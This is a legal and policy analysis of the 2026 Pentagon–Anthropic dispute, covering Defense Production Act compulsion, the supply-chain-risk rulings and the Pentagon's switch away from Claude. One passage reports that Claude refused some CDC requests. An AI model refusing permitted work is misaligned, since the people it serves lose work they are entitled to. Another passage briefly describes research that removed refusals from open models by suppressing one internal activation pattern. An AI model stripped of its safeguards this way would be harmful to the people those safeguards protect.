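An order to train a new version of Claude without its refusals would be much harder to defend. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, argue in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that developers build safety into a model during training, so removing it produces "a fundamentally different system". If that is right, the government would be ordering an item the company doesn't supply. The court record doesn't support their description of Hegseth's threat as an order of this kind, because the limits in dispute were in the contract.

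Their technical claim is also too strong. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals from 13 openly released chat models by suppressing a single pattern in the models' internal activity, with little change to their other abilities. A model without refusals may therefore be much the same system for many jobs. But Anthropic needs to show only that it doesn't sell such a model, not that the model would be radically different.

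The government has two replies. First, the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, which might cover training a model. Second, Anthropic already customizes its models, as it did with Claude Gov, so government lawyers could call further adaptation a service it performs. Anthropic would answer that it agreed to that work, and that doing so didn't commit it to making a very different product.

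How far the Act reaches beyond existing products was unsettled long before AI. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think officials can make companies accept orders for things they don't ordinarily produce. According to Rozenshtein, Baker thinks Congress should have stated such a power clearly but didn't. Under the major questions doctrine, courts have also grown wary of agencies that claim vast authority from ambiguous words. Rozenshtein connects this doctrine to the Supreme Court's recent decision against Trump's emergency tariffs.

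An order to retrain would also be hard to enforce. A developer could remove some refusals and report that it had done its best, and officials would struggle to show that it had held back, whereas an inspector can count the tanks a factory delivers. The engineers could also resign, since the Act can compel a company to perform a contract but not its employees to stay.

### Immunity for a company that complies

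A company that obeys an order under the Defense Production Act gets legal protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that this section doesn't expire with the rest of the Act.

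The law most clearly protects a company that puts government orders first when its other customers have to wait. In the 1970s, Eastern Air Lines won a verdict of about $24.5 million against McDonnell Douglas for delivering jets late. The manufacturer blamed Vietnam War work that the government had pressed it to put first. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict and held that even informal government requests for priority could excuse the delay.

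Immunity differs from indemnification in who bears the loss. Suppose the Army truck's AI model steers it into a bus, causing $400 million in damages. If the developer has an indemnity, the passengers collect and the government pays most of the bill. If the developer has immunity, the court dismisses the passengers' claim and they collect nothing from the developer. The government doesn't reimburse the developer, which has to cover its own legal costs. If the court decides that immunity doesn't apply, the developer owes the full judgment with no right to reimbursement, as the Agent Orange manufacturers learned in *Hercules*.

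It is uncertain whether immunity would cover the bus crash. The developer would say that the truck was using its model on the road only because of the government's order, and that the words "directly or indirectly" are broad enough to cover the result. The passengers would say that the order required a model but not the flaw that caused the crash. This resembles the argument over the government contractor defense, and *Hencely* would probably encourage a court to ask whether the government had directed the specific thing that went wrong.

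A developer that gives in to a threat could be worse off than one that receives an order. If Anthropic had signed an "all lawful uses" contract on February 27 to avoid compulsion, it would have had no order to comply with. It could have cited the McDonnell Douglas case, but a court might treat a negotiated contract as voluntary. A developer that plans to give in under protest may therefore want to ask for a written order.

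### The steel seizure case

If the Act doesn't authorize an order, the president probably can't issue it on his own authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. Truman argued that the army needed steel and that his powers as president and commander in chief allowed the seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3.

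Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that it came from neither. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents this kind of seizure power. Courts now more often follow the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

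An order for priority access to Claude would put the president in the strongest position, because Title I clearly authorizes it. An order to retrain Claude would put him in that position only if the Act covers new products. Otherwise, he would be relying on his own powers, as Truman did, to run part of a private company during a conflict. Lee and colleagues name *Youngstown* as a limit on such an order but don't work through Jackson's three situations.

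Seizing a model's weights would be the closest parallel. The 1950 Act originally included a power to requisition property. Truman's lawyers admitted they hadn't used it and called its procedures too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so officials who used the Act to take a copy of Claude from Anthropic's servers would be claiming an expired power. They might look instead to the Selective Service Act of 1948, which still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. But it covers goods that Congress authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and Claude is a commercial product.

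### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express things they don't believe. That limit helps a developer only if writing code or training a model counts as expression. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech, but allowed the government to regulate what the code does. In 2016 Apple raised a compelled speech argument when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case before a court ruled. In a separate iPhone case in New York, a magistrate judge refused the government's request because Congress had not granted the power it wanted. Rozenshtein points out that the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows some compulsion.

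An order that removed only contract terms would probably not compel speech. In 2006 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that cut federal funds to universities whose law schools kept out military recruiters. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that hosting recruiters didn't stop the schools from criticizing military policy. Anthropic could likewise supply Claude and continue to say that no model should control a weapon.

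An order to retrain a model comes closer to compelling speech. Anthropic trains Claude on written principles about how it should behave, and the company could argue that having to train against them would force it to write something it rejects. Two Supreme Court decisions would help this argument. In 2023 the Court held that Colorado couldn't make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the designs would be her own expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it recognized that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in that case that the answer might differ if a company handed those choices to an AI tool.

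The government could add that the public doesn't see a model's answers on a classified network, so no one would mistake them for Anthropic's opinions. Its case would also be stronger if the task were practical. Teaching a model to label trucks in drone video looks like engineering, while teaching it to defend a policy the company opposes looks much more like speech. Most military uses are closer to labeling trucks. The August ruling for Anthropic doesn't settle the question, because it concerned punishment for the company's public criticism, and the government had not ordered the company to retrain a model.

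### Taking the model and paying for it

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A rated order normally involves a contract price, so a company that was paid a fair price would have little further compensation to claim. The developer would have a stronger case if officials copied the model's weights, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property.

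The compensation could be large. During the Second World War, the Army took over a commercial laundry in Omaha for more than three years. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the government owed the owner compensation for customers lost during that time, as well as rent for the building. Anthropic could cite this case if a seizure drove away its customers. But the Army had shut the laundry's owner out of the business altogether, whereas Anthropic could keep selling its model if the government took only a copy.

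A separate statute, section 1498 of Title 28, covers government use of patents and copyrights. If the government uses a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission, the owner can sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims but can't get an order to stop the use. The statute also protects contractors who act with the government's authorization. If the Department's license ended and it kept running a copy of Claude it already held, Anthropic could seek compensation but probably couldn't stop the use through copyright law.

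Section 1498 doesn't authorize officials to demand files they don't have, and it doesn't cover trade secrets. It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights, since American copyright law requires a human author and an automated process sets the weights. Even if copyright does protect them, the Department might not infringe it by breaking the surveillance limit, because it had permission to run the model and would be breaking only a promise about what it would use the model for.

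### How a challenge would unfold

No public record shows that the government has issued a Defense Production Act order for an AI model over its developer's objection. AP reported in February that some experts thought using the Act this way would be unprecedented. No court has decided whether a usage policy is a term of sale, whether the Act applies to a model that its developer has never offered, or whether training a model is speech.

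Bullock expected a company to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and to immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. This makes sense for a company worried about money, since the Act protects it even if the order turns out to be illegal. A company worried that its model could cause deaths would have to hand it over and hope that the judge acted before the military used it, or refuse and risk prosecution, defending itself with arguments that no court has tested.

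The threat can therefore work without an order. Rozenshtein argued that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change a company's behavior. Jennifer Huddleston, quoted by the Cato Institute, said the February threats were an overstep and would also show other companies what the government was willing to do. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act this way would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Their warning carries some weight because the Act needs votes from both parties whenever it comes up for renewal.

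## Whether the government can penalize a refusal

The government excluded Anthropic under two laws that protect federal computer systems, but never ordered it to supply Claude. In August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down the exclusion under one law, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other. For now, a developer that refuses a military use can lose much more than the contract under negotiation.

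### Two laws on supply chain risk

Congress passed section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hegseth invoked both against Anthropic on March 3. The table compares the two sections using the courts' rulings and the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*.

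| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of War and a few other officials | The head of any executive agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
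| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology that agencies use |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Before the exclusion, unless an urgent security interest requires immediate action |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

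Suppose a company trains its model never to help design nerve gas and says so on its website. The company is nobody's adversary, and few people would say it had subverted its own product. But it did make the product refuse some requests, and a lawyer could describe that as manipulating how the product functions. Anthropic's two cases depend largely on whether Congress meant to cover such a company.

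Under both laws, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither law's definition of risk mentions who pays for accidents, so turning down a government offer to bear the liability would not affect whether a supplier counts as a supply chain risk.

### Michael's memo and the Venezuela query

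Hegseth announced the designation on Friday, February 27, and Michael signed the memo justifying it the following Monday. In it, he described a "potentially manageable" business negotiation that had become an unacceptable threat as Anthropic held to its limits, asked for an approval role and, in his view, grew "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

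Press reports identified the operation as the January raid in Venezuela in which US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, although the August ruling doesn't name it. In a March 17 court declaration, Michael said that an Anthropic executive had raised the question with a company that supplies the Department with operational software. Amodei told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use. He also said in his February 26 statement that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

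The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the record doesn't show what the executive was worried about. The executive may have been questioning the legality or morality of the raid, or whether Claude could do the job. If the concern was Claude's ability, the Department penalized a supplier for raising a safety question. The government contractor defense encourages suppliers to report dangers, but this part of the memo gives them a reason to keep quiet. A commander who hears secondhand during an operation that a supplier has doubts does need to know whether the supplier will cause trouble. But the Department could find that out by asking, and Amodei had given it an answer.

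Michael was also an awkward choice to assess the risk, since he was the official negotiating with Anthropic. The Department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said his office had taken over AI assessments after reorganizations in 2025. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". In April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

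### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She reviewed Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's post on X, and the designation under section 3252.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Amodei had publicly explained why the company wanted its two limits, and Lin held that the First Amendment protects such speech even when it grows out of a contract negotiation. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the Department had worked under the same limits for two years without raising a security concern, and first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute reached the press. The government's lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly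 alter Claude regardless of what its contract allowed. If so, Lin reasoned, signing the Department's terms would not have protected the company from punishment.

She also held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons, and let it respond, before imposing the penalties. Anthropic could then have corrected Michael's main fear, that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Michael repeated this fear in his March 17 declaration but left it out of another a week later. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version of the model.

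Lin read section 3252 as aimed at hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that if stubborn bargaining made a supplier an adversary, the Secretary could apply the label to any company he found difficult. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. His six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss the less intrusive measures he was supposed to have considered.

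Lin accepted that the Department can choose any AI vendor and can end Anthropic's contracts by lawful means, and she did not require it to keep buying Claude. She did not decide whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons. She also rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Thayer agreed with Lin that officials can't end judicial review by invoking national security, but thought she had given too little weight to the argument that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty. That uncertainty is a good reason to switch suppliers, which Amodei had offered to help the Department do, but a weaker reason to call the current one an adversary.

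### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit case concerned only the exclusion under section 4713. On April 8 the court refused to suspend that exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. The exclusion stayed in force throughout the spring and summer, even though Lin had blocked the designation under the older law.

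On September 25 the court ruled for the Department by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion (listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Katsas based the decision on how Anthropic builds Claude, not on any finding that the company meant harm. Anthropic disables some tasks, such as making biological weapons, and trains the model on its written principles. Katsas wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The dispute over the overseas operation had then left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

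This reasoning avoids the worst flaw in Michael's memo. Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is deployed, but that matters less if the company has already shaped the model's behavior in training. Each new version would also reflect new choices by the company. But the Department tests each version before using it and decides when to deploy it. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov.

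The majority also let stand the Department's finding that nothing less intrusive would work. The obvious alternative was for the Department to stop buying Claude. In the California case, the government answered that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, and Katsas likewise referred to the use of Claude "by the Department or its contractors". That objection has some force, because Claude reached the Maven system through Palantir. But the Department could have asked Palantir and its other prime contractors to remove Claude from the products they supply. That would have taken longer, since many contracts might have needed amending, but it would not have required a finding that Anthropic was a security risk.

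Anthropic learned of the exclusion on March 4, after Hegseth had decided on it. The majority held that giving notice after the decision was constitutional because the Department had notified the company promptly, explained its reasons, and given it a fair chance to contest the decision afterward. By June 4, three months into the exclusion, Anthropic had received the Department's decision on its request for reconsideration.

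Section 4713 allows officials to delay notice in an emergency, but it is hard to see one here. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Department's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. If the Department could safely use Claude until late summer, it could probably have waited a week for a letter from Anthropic. In August the D.C. Circuit had held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a Chinese military company, because the Pentagon had shown no particular urgency.

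On speech, the majority held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. The distinction is sound in principle, since an agency must be able to reject a supplier that won't accept an essential term. But it fits Michael's memo poorly, because he listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons the risk was rising.

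### The dissent and the meaning of "manipulate"

Judge Karen Henderson would have limited section 4713 to subversive or deceptive acts, so it would not have covered Anthropic's openly stated terms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary mistakenly attributes to her the majority's view that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk.

The text offers some support for both readings. The changes Congress made between 2010 and 2018 support the majority's reading, because they replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". Congress also put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts. Henderson's reading follows a common rule of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it, which here are sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. Without that rule,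 "manipulate the design" could describe any engineer who changes a product.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

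OpenAI illustrates their concern because it says it controls the filters around its models. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulating its function, running a filter that blocks a general's request probably does too. The Department has not treated OpenAI as a risk, and it would still have to find that exclusion was necessary. But if courts defer heavily to that finding, the law would give a developer little protection once the Department sought to exclude it. Google may be safer because it reportedly has to help adjust its filters when the government asks.

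Under the majority's reasoning, a working technical safeguard may put its developer at greater risk than a contractual limit would. Katsas relied partly on restrictions that had stopped Claude from completing a task. A company that puts all its limits in the contract and none in the model would avoid that part of the reasoning, but it would have no means of enforcing them. It would still face some risk, because Katsas also cited the disagreement over what Anthropic's contractual limits prohibited.

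### How both rulings can stand

The courts did not contradict each other about the statutes, because they applied different ones. Lin asked whether Anthropic was an adversary that might subvert a system, which is the risk Congress described in 2010. The D.C. Circuit asked whether any person might manipulate a product, which is the risk Congress described in 2018. A company can pose the second risk without posing the first.

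The two courts also reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed a presidential order to every agency, which called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with the company. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion from the Department's supply chain. A judge could see the broad measures as revenge and the narrow one as a purchasing decision.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on speech and notice, because the Constitution applies whichever statute an official cites. Hegseth made both designations on the same day and justified them largely with the same memo. He is unlikely to have acted out of hostility to Anthropic's speech in one and purely over a contract term in the other, so one of the courts has probably misjudged his motive.

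The D.C. Circuit and Lin, a federal judge in California, aren't bound by each other's rulings. Anthropic can therefore keep its victory under section 3252 and still have its products excluded from the Department's systems.

### The rehearing petition and the Ninth Circuit

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedent and with Lin's ruling.

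In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought there was a good chance that the full court would rehear the case, although such rehearings are rare. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case when Morse wrote on November 20. If it agrees to, it will ordinarily set aside the September judgment, but the exclusion would remain in force until the judges suspended it or decided the case.

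The government separately appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, on April 2. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin ruled in August. A final judgment normally replaces a temporary order, so the government would have to challenge the August judgment to undo her findings. If the Ninth Circuit then agreed with Lin about retaliation while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to hear the dispute.

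### What the government can do after a refusal

The government's mildest response to a refusal is not to buy from the developer. Both rulings leave the Department free to choose a supplier that accepts its terms. The main limit is that it can't end a contract merely to punish criticism. When Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, the government's lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no. Lin wrote that existing law had already settled the point.

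An agency can also exclude a supplier from its systems, which affects companies further down the supply chain. Under the September ruling, the Department can use section 4713 to refuse contracts with Anthropic and to stop other contractors from using Anthropic in their work for the Department. Under Lin's ruling, it can't use section 3252 to do so on these facts. A refusal to sell would rarely justify debarment, the usual way of barring a contractor. Officials use it mainly for offenses such as fraud or a serious failure to perform. It generally lasts no more than three years, and the company can respond before it becomes final.

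Hegseth's post went further, barring anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Just Security pointed out that this far exceeded his statutory authority. The government eventually conceded that no statute supported the ban and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. She held the ban unlawful because he had announced it without qualification and a contractor that ignored it risked losing military work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not revive the ban, since section 4713 covers only procurement.

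| Government response | California ruling, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit ruling, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from another supplier | Allowed, unless the aim is to punish speech | Allowed |
| Exclude the developer from the Department's systems, including through contractors | Unlawful under section 3252 | Lawful under section 4713 |
| Order every federal agency to stop using the developer's products | Unlawful as the government did it | Not before the court |
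| Bar military contractors from all dealings with the developer | Unlawful | Not before the court |

Suppose a shipbuilder uses Claude in a maintenance program that it supplies to the Navy, and also to plan ferry routes for a private customer. The exclusion covers the maintenance program but not the ferry routes. If the shipbuilder's engineers also use Claude to check calculations for a Navy hull, it is less clear whether the exclusion applies, because Claude isn't part of the delivered ship but may be helping to perform the Navy's work.

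A cautious company might avoid the problem by dropping Claude everywhere. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A lawful exclusion can therefore have some of the effect of the ban that Lin struck down. In that case, Anthropic said that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in fear or confusion. It estimated that the government's measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

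European procurement law would probably allow a narrower exclusion. An authority can reject a bidder that doesn't accept its contract conditions, but the European Union's 2014 procurement directive does not list refusing a term as a ground for excluding the bidder from other contracts. The closest ground is grave professional misconduct, which the EU's Court of Justice said in 2012 normally implies wrongful intent or fairly serious negligence. An exclusion on this ground can last at most three years, and the bidder can try to show that it has become reliable again. The EU's 2009 directive on defense contracts gives governments more discretion. They can exclude a supplier that is not reliable enough to rule out risks to national security, and they can rely on secret evidence. A defense ministry could use this to make an argument like Katsas's, but a court could still ask whether the exclusion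 was proportionate. Neither directive would support banning a supplier from doing business with other companies. An American developer might have less protection than a European one, because the 2009 directive lets each country decide whether to admit bidders from outside the EU.

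## What happened when suppliers refused

The effect of a refusal depends largely on whether the supplier can switch the product off and whether the customer can buy a similar one elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic couldn't switch off Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and its rivals had models nearly as good. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months.

### What a developer controls after delivery

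Anthropic supplies Claude Gov as a finished copy and can't see into it or switch it off afterward. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can sometimes block a harmful request as it happens, but those on Claude Gov can't. The limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance therefore depended on the customer keeping its promise.

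A developer has much more control when it hosts the model than when it delivers a copy. Suppose two Army offices use the same model to sort reports, one on its own server and the other through the developer's servers. If the developer concludes that both are using the model to track Americans, which the contract forbids, it can block the second office's account the same day. The first office can keep using its copy for years unless a court or its own commanders stop it. The developer may also never learn how a delivered copy is being used unless an insider or a journalist reveals it.

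A developer that has delivered a copy of its model can still withhold the next one. The customer loses little at first but more as rivals improve. Emil Michael said in September that the leading company in AI changes every month, "maybe every week", so a copy without updates could fall behind quickly. Wei and Shu want militaries to be able to replace any model, and they recommend systems that can keep working in a reduced mode. They consider a system that stops when its supplier leaves safer than one that carries on unchecked, but still "strategically brittle".

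The same lack of control helped Anthropic in court by countering Michael's fear of sabotage. A developer that hosts its model for the military would be able to enforce its limits more easily, but would have more trouble rebutting an accusation of sabotage.

### The refusals at the CDC

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic had trained the refusals into the model, so the company didn't have to notice the requests or decide anything about them.

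The court didn't describe the prompts. An obvious guess is that they asked about dangerous germs, because a public health laboratory and someone planning an attack might ask for the same information. Anthropic's effort to adapt the model to the agency's work took some time. In an email during its winter negotiations with the Department, Anthropic described the problem as "almost resolved".

Anthropic had no objection to the CDC's work, so the model was refusing a customer the company wanted to serve. A model receives the text of a request, often with little information about who sent it. This can also lead it to help with a request it should refuse. For example, an analyst who wants to follow a group of protesters could ask a model to merge three spreadsheets of phone locations, which would look like ordinary office work. Trained refusals are therefore better suited to stopping recipes for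 nerve gas than to stopping surveillance.

Anthropic addressed such refusals in national security work mainly with separate models, called Claude Gov. When it announced them in June 2025, it said they refused less often when handling classified material. A developer can thus reduce unwanted refusals and keep its contractual limits, but it then relies more heavily on the contract.

### Seven months to replace Claude

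Civilian agencies dropped Claude almost at once. On February 27, the day of Trump's order, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI tools. The Office of Personnel Management also blocked access. State Department officials told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". By the end of the next week, the Treasury had removed the company's models and the National Nuclear Security Administration had sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

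The Pentagon, which had called Anthropic a security risk, moved much more slowly. It had 180 days, until September 1, to remove the company's products. The war against Iran had just begun, and operators in the Middle East were using Claude inside Palantir's Maven system to manage data, The Next Web reported. Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

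The delay arose because developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. Palantir therefore had to rebuild parts of its software as well as install a new model, according to Air Force Times. A Pentagon technologist told the paper that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to automate their work.

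Some contractors moved to replace Claude faster than the military did. Alexander Harstrick, who invests in defense startups, said most of his companies were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements" and were already replacing it, according to Capital Brief. The Pentagon could give itself six months to replace Claude, but a startup that depends on Pentagon contracts can't risk being wrong about a ban.

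Other AI models were available but not ready to replace Claude. In February, an administration official told Axios that competing models "are just behind" for specialized government work (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). By April, generals were calling small AI startups (Stone, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, 2026). In June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

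The Department missed its deadline by about a month. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the Department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the same on CBS and added that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

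Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He and Sankar both had reasons to describe the switch as painless, and neither gave error rates. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's platform, which didn't allow users to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

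The episode changed how the Pentagon buys AI. Michael said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the military had made a mistake by relying on a single model, and he made buying several his "number one idea". The next developer to refuse will probably have less bargaining power than Anthropic had, because the Department will already be using other models.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

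The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic's revenue in February was running at $14 billion a year. Anthropic mainly feared that military contractors and other customers would leave, which might cost it several billion dollars.

Some of that damage occurred. One partner that paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But Anthropic kept growing. In the days after the designation, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and in April Anthropic said its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year.

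This growth doesn't prove that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Judge Rita Lin blocked most of the measures on March 26, less than a month after they began, so the full ban's effect is unknown. Demand for AI was also rising fast, and Anthropic might have grown even more without the dispute. The company still considers the danger serious, and warned in its prospectus for a stock market listing that government actions could reduce revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The public filing in late October also listed the Pentagon among the risks to the business, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026).

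Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest technology. On April 7 the company said it would share its Mythos model with selected organizations to help them secure their software. It briefed senior officials at several agencies, and on April 17 Amodei met White House officials for talks the company called "productive and constructive". News reports said the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not entirely in agreement about the company.

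Officials thus treated Anthropic more gently where it had something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Mythos was useful to them partly because it was unusually good at finding software flaws, and defending networks didn't conflict with the company's two limits.

The refusal probably did little to prevent the uses Anthropic objected to. The Department kept its "any lawful use" policy and signed with other suppliers on broader terms. The refusal may have had some indirect effects, since the dispute prompted bills in Congress, and public criticism led OpenAI to strengthen its surveillance terms in March. It also did not cover most of what Claude was doing in the war. Amodei said in June that if Claude had played a role in the Minab strike, that kind of use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

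### Google and Project Maven

Google faced a similar choice over Project Maven in 2018 and avoided a confrontation by letting its subcontract, reportedly worth at least $9 million, expire. After the work became public, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. On June 1 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. A week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

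The government criticized Google but didn't punish it. General Joseph Dunford, then the country's top military officer, told senators in 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly helped the Chinese military. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and Palantir eventually took over the central role. The software Google's employees didn't want to work on became the Maven system, which was using Claude in 2026.

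Seven years after Google's employees won a decision about one contract, the company reversed the policy behind that decision. In February 2025 it removed the pledge about weapons and surveillance from its principles, and in April 2026 it agreed to supply its Gemini models for classified work.

Timing probably explains much of why the Pentagon treated Google differently from Anthropic. Google left at the end of a contract, when the Pentagon did not yet depend on its work. Google also did not ask the Pentagon to accept a limit on future use.

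### SpaceX and Microsoft

SpaceX had the technical control that Anthropic lacked, because it could decide where its Starlink satellite internet service worked. Ukraine's army used Starlink after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and asked Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, to extend coverage there. Musk refused. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", and that US sanctions barred the company from providing service in Crimea without government approval.

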